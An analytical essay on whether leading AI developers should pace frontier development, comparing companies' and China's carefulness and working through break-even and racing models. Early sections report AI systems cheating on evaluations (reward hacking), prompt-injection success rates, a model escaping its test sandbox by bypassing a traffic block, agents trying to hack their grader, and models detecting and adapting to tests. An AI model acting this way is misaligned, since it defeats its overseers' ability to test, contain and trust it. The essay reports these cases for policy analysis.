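Tests of the models show larger but less consistent differences. The security company Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. One test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures reward hacking, or cheating to get a good score without doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Open-weight models from Z.ai, Moonshot and Nvidia were among the worst, but two closed American models, xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%), cheated even more often. Yet Gray Swan reports a rate of only 8.0% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon. Two models from one company can therefore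 differ more than the best models of rival companies.

The ranking also changes with the test. In prompt injection, an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads. These attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time, the lowest rate. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports success rates of 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against a model from Nvidia, an American company.

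The incidents of 2026 are even harder to use as a measure of care, because a company with no recorded incidents may not be looking for them. StartupCafe's *Un model de inteligență artificială chinezesc a scăpat dintr-un mediu de testare* cites a public tally that listed seven security incidents each for Anthropic and OpenAI, and one for Meta. The two companies with the best safety grades thus had the most incidents in the tally. They may test more dangerous models, or they may look harder and report more of what they find.

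Moonshot's Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment in August 2026, by using coding tools to get around a badly configured block on web traffic. According to The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, it did not try to break into other organizations' systems, unlike some American models. The researchers still thought it lacked proper safeguards against hacking. OpenAI got the best result on Gray Swan's cheating test four months after its agents attacked Hugging Face and tried to hack their grader. OpenAI may have improved quickly, or the test may miss problems that appear only in unreleased models working in large groups.

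All this suggests that Anthropic, OpenAI and probably Google take more care than xAI, and that nobody can reliably say which of the three is the most careful. A company worried about losing the lead to one of its two peers has a much weaker case against slowing down than one worried about losing it to xAI.

### How careful Chinese developers are

Chinese companies publish less about safety. Anthropic cites a 2025 count in which only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had still not published a safety framework, in which a company states which AI abilities would be dangerous and what it would do about them. The institute attributed much of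 the scores it gave Z.ai and Alibaba to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own efforts, and said that relying on government guidance as a strategy for highly advanced AI was "complete passivity".

Regulation still matters to some extent. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer many generative AI services to the public. The assessments focus on political and other forbidden content, which has little to do with losing control of AI. A government-backed framework from September 2025 does discuss loss of control, but it is only guidance. American officials can also intervene. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security.

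The best evidence of a difference in safeguards comes from CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI. Using a common technique for getting around safeguards, CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. That model dates from 2025, but Anthropic also cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused dangerous weapons-related requests far less often than American frontier models. Anthropic competes with these companies and chose which results to cite, but it didn't produce them.

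Another official evaluation, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measures capability, though people sometimes cite it as evidence about safety. Its tests include turning a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). A model that scores low on these tests is less dangerous, but the scores reflect the size of the American lead and don't measure how careful Moonshot is.

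Chinese developers currently have weaker safeguards, but their systems are also weaker. If they took the lead without improving their safeguards, the most capable systems in the world would be poorly protected. Safeguards matter even more when developers publish a model's weights, because anyone can then remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the model. Anthropic notes that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving away from publishing the weights of their best models.

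The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. That is plausible, but it is also true of American models. Rendall and colleagues point out that frontier systems can often detect tests, and some adapt their behaviour in response. The warning is a good reason to be careful about installing Chinese models in power stations, but it doesn't help compare how likely American and Chinese developers are to lose control.

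### What China is trying to build

A developer that isn't trying to build human-level AI has less reason to run the experiments most likely to end in a loss of control. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers care more about putting AI to use than about building human-level AI, and the project he compares to the Manhattan Project is for making chips. But he also notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building artificial general intelligence, which they could pursue even if their government doesn't share that goal.

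Rendall and colleagues agree that China isn't obviously racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organizations associated with the United States. But public behaviour is weak evidence about secret plans. China could also change its aims if it unexpectedly took the lead, or if American talk of a race persuaded its leaders that they were in one.

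For now, this evidence makes it seem less likely that China would rush to build superintelligence if it took the lead. It offers little reassurance about a Chinese lead in cyberattacks or drones, because China's armed forces and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence.

### Would an authoritarian lead endanger freedom?

Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always depended on people to watch and punish others, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. Better AI would make such surveillance cheaper and more widespread, and China exports the technology to other autocrats. Anthropic adds that China's army is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks, and that it could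 start using a new ability within weeks. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me."

There is strong evidence of domestic repression in China, but that repression doesn't require a lead in AI. A government can watch its citizens with a model seven months behind the best, so an American slowdown would do little to help or harm people in Xinjiang. A lead matters more for what China could do to other countries, but the evidence on that is thinner.

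Bauschard, who treats the argument as a debate coach would, objects that it jumps from China being authoritarian and perhaps taking the lead to China dominating democracies. For that to happen, China would need a specific ability that democracies couldn't counter, that worked outside the laboratory, and that lasted beyond the arrival of the next model. Drones, for example, also need minerals, factories and trained crews. This is a good objection to the claim as Amodei states it. But factories are one of China's strengths, so a better model might be what its drone force lacks, and a cyberattack hardly needs factories. Parrack's figures, however, imply that even with the best model, China would have only about a ninth of America's computing power to run it on.

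Other critics question the assumption that China would use a lead aggressively. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a Chinese lead would be frightening only if China were aggressive and threatening, and that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look to another like preparations for attack and the other responds in kind. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly argues that American efforts to hold China back risk a conflict and obstruct a global framework for AI safety. A Chinese lead could still be harmful, but these arguments show that trying to prevent one can also do harm,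 which belongs in the comparison.

An American lead could also threaten freedom. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. Amodei himself ranks AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments, because the companies control data centres and frontier models and can influence millions of users. M is therefore above zero for every leader. It is probably lower for a country with elections and independent courts than for a one-party state, but the difference depends on those institutions continuing to work.

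### Pacing as seen from China

Many Chinese commentators regard American calls for pacing as part of an effort to contain China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes several experts who see no real disagreement between Amodei and the officials who oppose him. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, says the leaders want everyone else to slow down because they find it harder to stay ahead, and predicts that no company will slow down. Zhou Mi, of an academy for trade research, thinks Americans assume that other countries would treat them as they would treat others. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said more generally that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper the governance of AI.

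The experts have a point about Amodei's plan, which combines pacing with tighter chip controls and openly aims to preserve the American lead. Ma's prediction has been less accurate, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026. The Global Times isn't a reliable guide to what Chinese leaders say in private. But if those leaders share this suspicion, they will probably dismiss even a sincere slowdown as a trick, and then it won't encourage them to slow down too.

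### What a careful developer gains by staying in front

A leader only slightly more careful than its rivals might still be justified in staying ahead if it also made them safer. Anthropic argues that it has this effect because it can study the most dangerous systems, others copy its good practices, and governments listen to it.

Access to advanced models clearly helps research. Amodei calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight into how to build AI well. But a company can get this benefit by being near the front, without being first. A company three months behind has models about as good as the leader's were three months ago, and researchers could have learned a great deal from those too. Independent researchers can study open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by about four months, and leading companies can also let outsiders in, as Anthropic has begun to do with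 embedded evaluators.

The main evidence that a company can influence its rivals by example is Amodei's own account. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he asked new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few had done so, he writes, the other companies almost always became much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The mechanism is believable, though he has an obvious interest in believing it. Safety frameworks fit the pattern, since Anthropic published one in September 2023 and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI now have them too.

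But companies can also copy each other in backing away from safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, some citing what competitors might do. In an earlier interview in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei had contrasted Anthropic's record of keeping its commitments with that of some other companies, but that comparison has been harder to make since Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026. Anthropic's influence also doesn't depend entirely on leading. Amodei told the same audience that Anthropic sometimes follows others' good ideas, and he admits that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front.

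The leading companies have a voice in policy. Amodei writes that Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find software vulnerabilities proved that AI had become important to national strategy, and that many policymakers are now more open to acting. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord that advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposes. But a company can also use its voice for other purposes. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, pressed for chip controls, which would also hold back the company's Chinese competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. He thinks evaluators without government backing would either end up working for the companies or be too weak to check them, and compares the arrangement to the auditor Arthur Andersen's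 relationship with Enron.

Amodei concedes that these gains have a drawback. A leading company can do more to raise rivals' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." A strong new Claude model puts pressure on OpenAI and Google to respond, and gives the Chinese companies that distil it something better to copy. Nobody has measured whether the improvement in rivals' safety practices outweighs this acceleration. A careful company could keep much of the benefit with much less of the harm by staying slightly behind the frontier, since most of the benefits require only being near it and most of the acceleration comes from advancing it.

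### Founded to be more careful

Three of the leading AI companies were started because their founders believed someone more careful should develop AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December as a nonprofit that promised to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

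The researchers who left OpenAI over its pace founded Anthropic in 2021. Explaining their reasoning, Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend on the choices of the people who build it, so a company that made good choices and influenced others could make the world safer than if it had never existed. He insists that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in March 2023 and incorporated xAI the same month. When he presented the company in July, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it in a good way.

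In all three cases the founders treated the race as inevitable and joined it, which gave the next founders one more company to worry about. The field would probably have become crowded anyway, since the money attracted companies such as Meta and Mistral that never claimed to be entering for safety reasons. But OpenAI did much to attract them by releasing ChatGPT, which started the commercial rush.

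The founders' belief in their own care also doesn't reliably indicate how careful their companies became. In the July 2026 grades, Anthropic came first, OpenAI second and xAI seventh of nine. More entrants also make a careless one more likely. Rendall and colleagues describe this as the unilateralist's curse, where the least cautious party determines what happens when several decide independently whether something is safe. A company founded to be more careful than its rivals can lower the average risk, but if its success draws others in, it can still raise the risk from the most reckless developer.

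### Questions to ask about a particular rival

1. Which company or country would actually take the lead? If Anthropic slowed down alone, it would more likely be OpenAI or Google than DeepSeek.
2. Is the fear that the rival would lose control of its AI, or that it would control it and use it badly? If both, how likely is each?
3. Do the comparisons of safety use the same test on each side's best models, and did someone other than the competitors run it? Scores for capability don't count.
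4. How many percentage points would the change of leader add to the chance of losing control? If the honest answer is a range that includes zero, carelessness can't carry much of the argument.
5. Does the rival publish its models' weights, and would it still do so if it had the best model in the world?
6. Is it trying to build human-level AI or to automate AI research, or does it mostly want to put existing AI to use?
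7. What could it do to other countries or companies with a lead that it can't do now, and what would stop it?
8. Who says that the rival is worse, and would they gain from a race?

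## Weighing a lost lead against the risk of racing

Slowing down can be the better choice even if it might permanently hand the lead to a worse rival, because racing might end in a catastrophe that slowing would have avoided. The choice depends partly on how likely the slowdown is to lose the lead. Slowing is better until that chance reaches the break-even probability, above which racing is better.

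### The break-even probability

Suppose a careful company or country is ahead. Let pR be the probability of catastrophe if it races, pS the probability if it slows and still leads, and pB the probability if the rival leads. Catastrophe has a value of 0, survival with the careful actor ahead has a value of 1, and survival with the rival ahead has a value of w. If w is 0.5, survival with the rival ahead is halfway between catastrophe and the best outcome.

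In the simplest case racing keeps the lead for certain, so its expected value is 1 − pR. Slowing loses the lead with probability q, and its expected value is

(1 − q)(1 − pS) + q(1 − pB)w

Slowing is better when this is more than 1 − pR, which is true when

q < (pR − pS) / [(1 − pS) − (1 − pB)w]

The fraction divides the risk that slowing removes by what the careful actor loses if it slows and the rival gets ahead.

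Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the careful actor races, 10% if it slows and keeps the lead, and 30% if the rival takes the lead, with w at 0.5. Leading after a slowdown is worth 0.90, and the rival's lead is worth 0.70 × 0.5, or 0.35, so losing the lead lowers the value by 0.55. Slowing while keeping the lead reduces the risk by 0.10, so the careful actor should slow if it thinks the chance of losing the lead is below 0.10 / 0.55, or about 18%.

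If the rival would use its lead almost as well (w = 0.9), the limit rises to about 37%. If racing carries only a 12% risk, slowing removes just two percentage points of risk, and the limit falls to about 4%.

Assuming that racing always keeps the lead makes racing look better than it is. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one side can win a race, and that nothing guarantees it will be the United States. If the careful actor has a 10% chance of losing the lead even at full speed, racing is worth 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.35, or 0.755, and the limit in the first example rises from 18% to about 26%.

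The formula also treats every lost lead as permanent. If the careful actor has a 50% chance of regaining the lead in time, and regaining it is as good as never having lost it, only half of the losses count. The limit in the first example then doubles to about 36%. With both changes, it is about 45%.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable chance of losing the lead |
|---|---|
| pR = 20%, pS = 10%, pB = 30%, w = 0.5 | 18% |
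| The same, but w = 0.9 | 37% |
| The same as the first row, but pR = 12% | 4% |
| The same as the first row, with a 10% chance of losing the lead while racing | 26% |
| The same as the first row, with a 50% chance of regaining a lost lead | 36% |
| The first row with both of these chances | 45% |

When the rival is much like the careful actor, the limit can reach 100%. Suppose the rival's lead is as risky as the careful actor's own racing (pB = pR) and the rival would use its lead equally well (w = 1). Losing the lead is then no worse than racing, so slowing is at least as good as racing, however likely the loss is. A company whose nearest rival is about as careful as itself is close to this case, so it can't easily claim that it races to protect everyone else, though it may have strong commercial reasons to race.

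A different slowdown also needs different inputs. Slowing for a year will usually lower pS more than slowing for a month, but it will also raise q, so the limit for one is a poor guide to the limit for the other.

### Which inputs people disagree about

The formula's numerator depends on how much a slowdown would reduce the risk of catastrophe, though people often argue about how large that risk is. In an example from AI Futures Project, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation based on risk assessments reduces this to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. With these figures, even if the rival's lead were as risky as racing and its victory were as bad as a catastrophe (w = 0), slowing would still be better as long as the chance of losing the lead was below 58%.

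Others think the overall risk is much smaller. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. If racing carries a 5% risk, slowing halves that risk, the rival's lead carries a 7.5% risk, and w is 0.5, the limit is about 5%. Two people with the same opinion of China can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how risky AI is.

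The amount of risk a slowdown removes also depends on how long it lasts. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes plans that need different amounts of political will. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years for safety work, while action by the US government might allow one to three years. A leading company acting alone could use its own lead of two to nine months. Someone optimistic about the international plan may reasonably doubt that a company acting alone would achieve much.

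The value of a world led by the rival, w, also matters, although less than one might expect. Bessent's remark that there is no day after tomorrow if China wins suggests a w of about zero. In the first example, that lowers the limit from 18% to 11%, which still leaves room for a cautious slowdown. The rival's risk of catastrophe, pB, matters even less. Raising it from 20% to 40% lowers the limit only from 20% to 17%, because a world led by the rival is already assigned a much lower value.

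*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates a different break-even point, which is how bad a catastrophe must be before a state would pause out of self-interest. In its model, each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which removes the risk. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1. In the harshest case, losing without one is worth 0, and a catastrophe does harm of size C, which can be more than 1.

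If the two states are equally capable and moderately uncertain who would win, the paper's formulas imply that a state should pause when C is at least about 0.8, provided its rival pauses too. If the rival races, C must be at least about 2.2. A state with a 73% chance of winning at equal effort should pause alone when C is at least about 0.7, because it is less likely to lose by pausing. When C is high enough for a joint pause but too low for pausing alone, each state would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.

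This also helps to interpret w. If someone says that losing to China would be worth nothing but thinks human extinction would be much worse than nothing, their w isn't zero. At a C of 2.2, it is about 0.69. The model favors pausing by assuming that a pause removes all the risk, and it treats the whole contest as a single decision. The work has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. The model's equations still show that fear of a rival doesn't automatically make racing the self-interested choice.

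### A race in which teams cut corners

The break-even formula takes the danger of racing as an input. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) tries to explain where that danger comes from. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI turns out safe, so a winner at 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

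The larger the number µ is, the more skill decides the winner and the less a team can gain by cutting corners. The teams also have a level of enmity, e. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster 0, and another team's success 1 − e, which plays the same role as w. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount, each unit of the cut raises its chance of winning by 1/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, the chance of success times the enmity. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses

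s = µ/(en)

or complete safety if this is more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions.

If every team knows every capability, the leader knows the size of its lead and chooses a safety level equal to that lead divided by e, up to complete safety. It chooses this level because the team behind then has no reason to cut corners to overtake it. A leader that is only slightly ahead therefore takes few precautions. In a third case, each team knows only its own capability, and less capable teams take greater risks. The paper's formulas give the following chances of a disaster when µ is 2.

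| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it slightly when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. If µ is 4 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

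In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, teams that know more about each other's capabilities, or even about their own, are usually more dangerous. Public benchmark scores that show a leader its rival is close might therefore encourage it to cut corners. But the teams in the model can't make agreements with each other, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement needs. The result is a reason to worry about constant comparisons during a race, but not a reason to hide from rivals whether each of them has slowed down.

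The model also supports part of the case for protecting a lead, since a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions. But when capabilities are public and enmity is at its maximum, the leader uses its entire lead for safety, unless it reaches complete safety first. That is close to Amodei's position. Bessent treats the lead as something to keep, and a leader that did so in this model would give up safety and gain nothing in return.

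### What each laboratory gains from speed

Gan drops Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In his model, three equally capable laboratories go through a takeoff, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three hope to gain. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its compute for making its models more capable, uses another 5% for safety research, and serves customers with the rest.

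Using a capable model carries a risk that builds up each month, and training a stronger one carries a further risk because nobody knows its properties yet. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts both risks, at every later level of capability, to about 36% of what they would have been. Slowing down gives researchers more time to learn before each step, but it also means spending longer at each level while the risk from use builds up.

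A laboratory that finishes earlier collects its reward sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize, such as market leadership. In the main scenario, a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. A laboratory a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

Gan calculates how much a month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the months, before a laboratory would accept it. A racing laboratory accepts another month only if it cuts the hazard by at least 0.083. Under a common rule that limits every laboratory at once, the industry as a whole would accept the month for a cut of only 0.0025.

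The racing figure, 0.083, is 33 times the figure under the common rule. Impatience accounts for 0.0025 of it, as it does under the common rule. Another 0.005 arises because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. The remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize. When all three laboratories slow down together, somebody still wins the prize, so as a group they lose nothing from that contest.

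| Who slows down | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One laboratory alone | 0.06%, with rivals at 35% | 69 months for the one, about 20 for its rivals | 57% |
| All three, by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| All three, for as long as suits them jointly | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

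If every laboratory also had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the last figure would fall to about 4%. If the laboratories had to spend the 25% but faced no limit on speed, they would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk would still be about 54%.

### Why one laboratory's restraint achieves little

When one laboratory slows to the speed set by the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls by 18 points, which is 27% of the reduction if all three slowed to that speed. A milder slowdown by one laboratory achieves about the same fraction of the joint reduction. If one laboratory slows to a 10% research share, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

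Most of the benefit comes from the restrained laboratory itself. Gan's equations imply that even if its rivals had not slowed, the risk would have fallen to about 61%, because one of the three sources of danger had almost stopped adding to it. The rivals' response lowers the risk by only about four more percentage points. This further reduction is uncertain because it depends on how valuable the prize is compared with what each laboratory keeps anyway. With a smaller prize, rivals could respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

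The laboratory that slows down finishes about 49 months after its rivals, and by Gan's formula its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%. That explains why a company wouldn't slow down willingly.

But the model doesn't show that slowing alone makes the world more dangerous. In the model, the new leaders are exactly as careful as the old one, so the laboratory that slows down suffers a commercial loss while everyone else gets an 18-point reduction in risk. This would become an argument against restraint only if the rivals were less careful, by enough to cancel that reduction.

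The number of competitors matters here, as it does for Armstrong and colleagues. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. He also finds that laboratories would slow to the speed of the common rule if each immediately published all its capability findings, because nobody could then get ahead. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' apparently conflicting result that knowing a rival is close encourages a team to cut corners. In practice, publication would be slower and less complete, and foreign rivals could read it too.

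### How far to trust these numbers

Gan takes his scenario inputs of 18 months and 75% from AI Futures Project, which offers them as example numbers and is highly uncertain about both. He also assumes that racing laboratories put half of their compute into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose this split. His model therefore can't confirm that racing is this fast or this dangerous, but it estimates how much a common rule would change things if it were.

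That estimate depends above all on whether safety research gets results. If researchers learned nothing from the extra time, the laboratories would only spend longer exposed to dangerous systems, and neither a racing laboratory nor a common rule would slow development. Gan sets the rate of learning by assuming that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. These figures also come from AI Futures Project, which gave the 40% for a system of regulation, not a pause. Anyone who thinks a year of research would achieve much less should expect much less from the common rule.

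The benefit of a common rule also depends on how dangerous racing is. If racing carries a 25% risk, the rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the risk from racing is below about 12%, no strength of contest is consistent with the assumed racing speed. If a head start mattered half as much as Gan assumes, racing laboratories would use only 8% of their compute for capability research, and the risk would be 49%.

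The benefit of the common rule holds up better. When Gan doubles the length of a full-speed takeoff to 36 months, the rule still reduces the risk to about 4%, although the takeoff lasts 84 months under the rule. But each of his laboratories chooses one speed and keeps to it, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) pause when they are close to a safety threshold and race when they are far beyond it.

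The most important limitation for the argument about China is that Gan leaves out foreign rivals. A 69-month takeoff would be more than four years longer than a race, but AI Futures Project thinks American pacing alone could gain at most about a year. If so, the 12-month case in the table is the relevant one, with a 47% chance of catastrophe. Lowering that chance to 6% would require China to follow the rule too.

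Even the 12-month case strongly supports slowing if one accepts its inputs. With pR at 75%, pS at 47%, w at 0.5 and the rival's lead as risky as racing, the break-even probability is about 69%. Someone who rejects the 75% would need to recalculate the break-even probability rather than scale it down, because changing pR also changes the denominator.

### How final each loss is

A catastrophe is by definition permanent, and it would harm both sides. Losing the lead could mean anything from a year-long setback to subjection, which might also be permanent. A government that used AI to watch and police its people could be very hard to overthrow, and if it could also disarm its rivals, it would face little resistance from abroad.

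There are reasons to doubt that a lost lead would usually go that far. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could stop even a superintelligence from neutralizing another country's nuclear weapons. Other analysts they cite think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. The country that fell behind could still deter an attack, steal or copy what it lacked, and negotiate, none of which would be possible after a catastrophe such as human extinction.

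The comparison also depends on whose interests count. A lost lead hurts one side and may help the other, while a catastrophe hurts everyone. An American official may therefore choose a lower w than someone in a third country would, without either being mistaken. They should expect to disagree about how much risk is worth taking to keep America ahead.

A takeover by AI could become irreversible well before anyone recognizes it. AI Futures Project suggests several points that could count as the moment of takeover, from an early one, when a company's chief executive can no longer switch off its data centre, to a late one, when more than a billion people are dead. By the late point, governments may long since have lost the power to intervene. A country that is losing its lead, by contrast, can usually see the gap closing, although a secret project or a stolen model could hide part of it.

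A country that slows down can therefore see how fast its rivals are gaining and, if researchers use the time to study its systems, learn how dangerous those systems are. But it can't learn how a rival would behave with a permanent lead without letting the rival have one.

Being able to change course can be very valuable. In the first example, racing carries a 20% risk and slowing 10%. These figures could be averages over two equally likely cases. In one, AI is fairly easy to control and the risk is 5% at either speed. In the other, racing carries a 35% risk and slowing 15%. If researchers learned early in the slowdown which case was true, the careful actor could return to full speed in the easy case and stay slow in the hard one.

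Suppose also that a short slowdown is only a quarter as likely to lose the lead as a full one. The limit for the full slowdown then rises from 18% to about 31%. Slowing becomes more attractive, even though the rival hasn't changed, because the careful actor no longer risks its lead for long if it didn't need to slow down.

This works only if the research gives a clear answer in time. Months of ambiguous results could use up the lead, and the actor might then feel it had to race after all. A racing developer also learns, and it can study stronger systems sooner. But it learns about each system only after building it, which is too late if that system escapes control.

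Slowing also leaves more time to reach an agreement. Fist and colleagues recommend diplomacy partly because it keeps open the option of international cooperation on the risks of automated AI research. Supporters of racing could argue that a larger lead improves a country's negotiating position. It may, but this helps only if the country is eventually willing to trade some of its lead for the agreement.

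### The best case for each side

The best argument for racing is that a slowdown would achieve little. The careful actor controls only its own speed. If it holds back for a few months, its researchers get a few extra months on a problem that may turn out to be easy or may take decades, and the extra time changes little either way. Meanwhile, the rival catches up and adds to the danger. The careful actor may then have too little lead to slow down when the systems become truly dangerous and time to study them is most valuable.

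Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the leader races, 8% if it slows down and keeps its lead, and 30% if the rival takes the lead. Suppose also that w, the value of avoiding catastrophe under the rival's lead relative to the current leader's, is 0.2 because the rival would use its power badly. If racing keeps the lead for certain and a lost lead is never regained, slowing down is better only if the chance of losing the lead by doing so is below 3%. Hardly any slowdown could keep the chance that low.

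The argument that slowing down would cede the lead to less careful rivals is serious, but part of it supports saving the lead for a later slowdown rather than never slowing down. Anyone who makes it should be able to say when to slow down. It is also doubtful that racing keeps the lead as long as other states can steal what the laboratories build.

One reason to slow down is that racing may make rivals more likely to race too, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI*. If they are right, pR should include the danger from a rival that speeds up in response, and the chance of losing the lead while racing should also be higher. Rendall and colleagues add that racing could lead to war. Governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so each side could believe it would win, and a country that feared falling permanently behind might attack first. pR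 should include the risk of such a war even if every AI system follows its instructions.

The slower actor may also be able to recover. Parrack argues that America's compute advantage would let it field several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker, if the two countries' systems were about equally good. That would make a brief loss of the lead less harmful and easier to reverse.

Suppose racing carries a 25% risk, slowing 10%, and a rival's lead 30%, with w at 0.5. If the careful actor has a 10% chance of losing the lead while racing and a 50% chance of regaining a lost one, the break-even probability is about 62%. Racing is the better choice only if the chance of losing the lead by slowing is higher than that.

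Slowing reduces risk by two percentage points in the case for racing and by 15 in the case for slowing. If the defender of racing accepted the 15-point reduction by raising pR to 23%, and changed nothing else, the limit would rise from under 3% to about 19%. If the defender instead kept the two-point reduction but accepted everything else in the case for slowing, the limit would rise to about 17%. Both changes together would raise it to 62%. In this example, the disagreement about the rival and about whether a lead can be kept or regained matters nearly as much as the disagreement about what a slowdown would achieve.

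Someone judging a real proposal should therefore ask how the extra months will be used, as well as how bad the rival is. A plan gives some reason to think that slowing will reduce the risk if it specifies which dangers researchers will study, how much compute they will have, and what results would justify speeding up again. If a company slows down alone, the danger from its rivals remains however well it uses the time.

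## Conditional restraint by companies

A company that slows down alone gives up part of its lead while its rivals go on much as before. In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what three could achieve together. A company can avoid this problem through conditional restraint, which means promising to slow down, or to stay slow, only while its rivals do something specified.

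### The parts of a conditional promise

A company could promise to stop training larger models once outside inspectors confirm that two named rivals have stopped, and to start again thirty days after either rival does. This promise specifies what triggers the pause, what evidence is needed that the rivals have stopped, who outside the company judges that evidence, and when the pause ends. Most real promises lack at least one of these. A company that acts as its own judge can always find that its rivals haven't done enough, and rivals can't plan around a promise that may end without notice.

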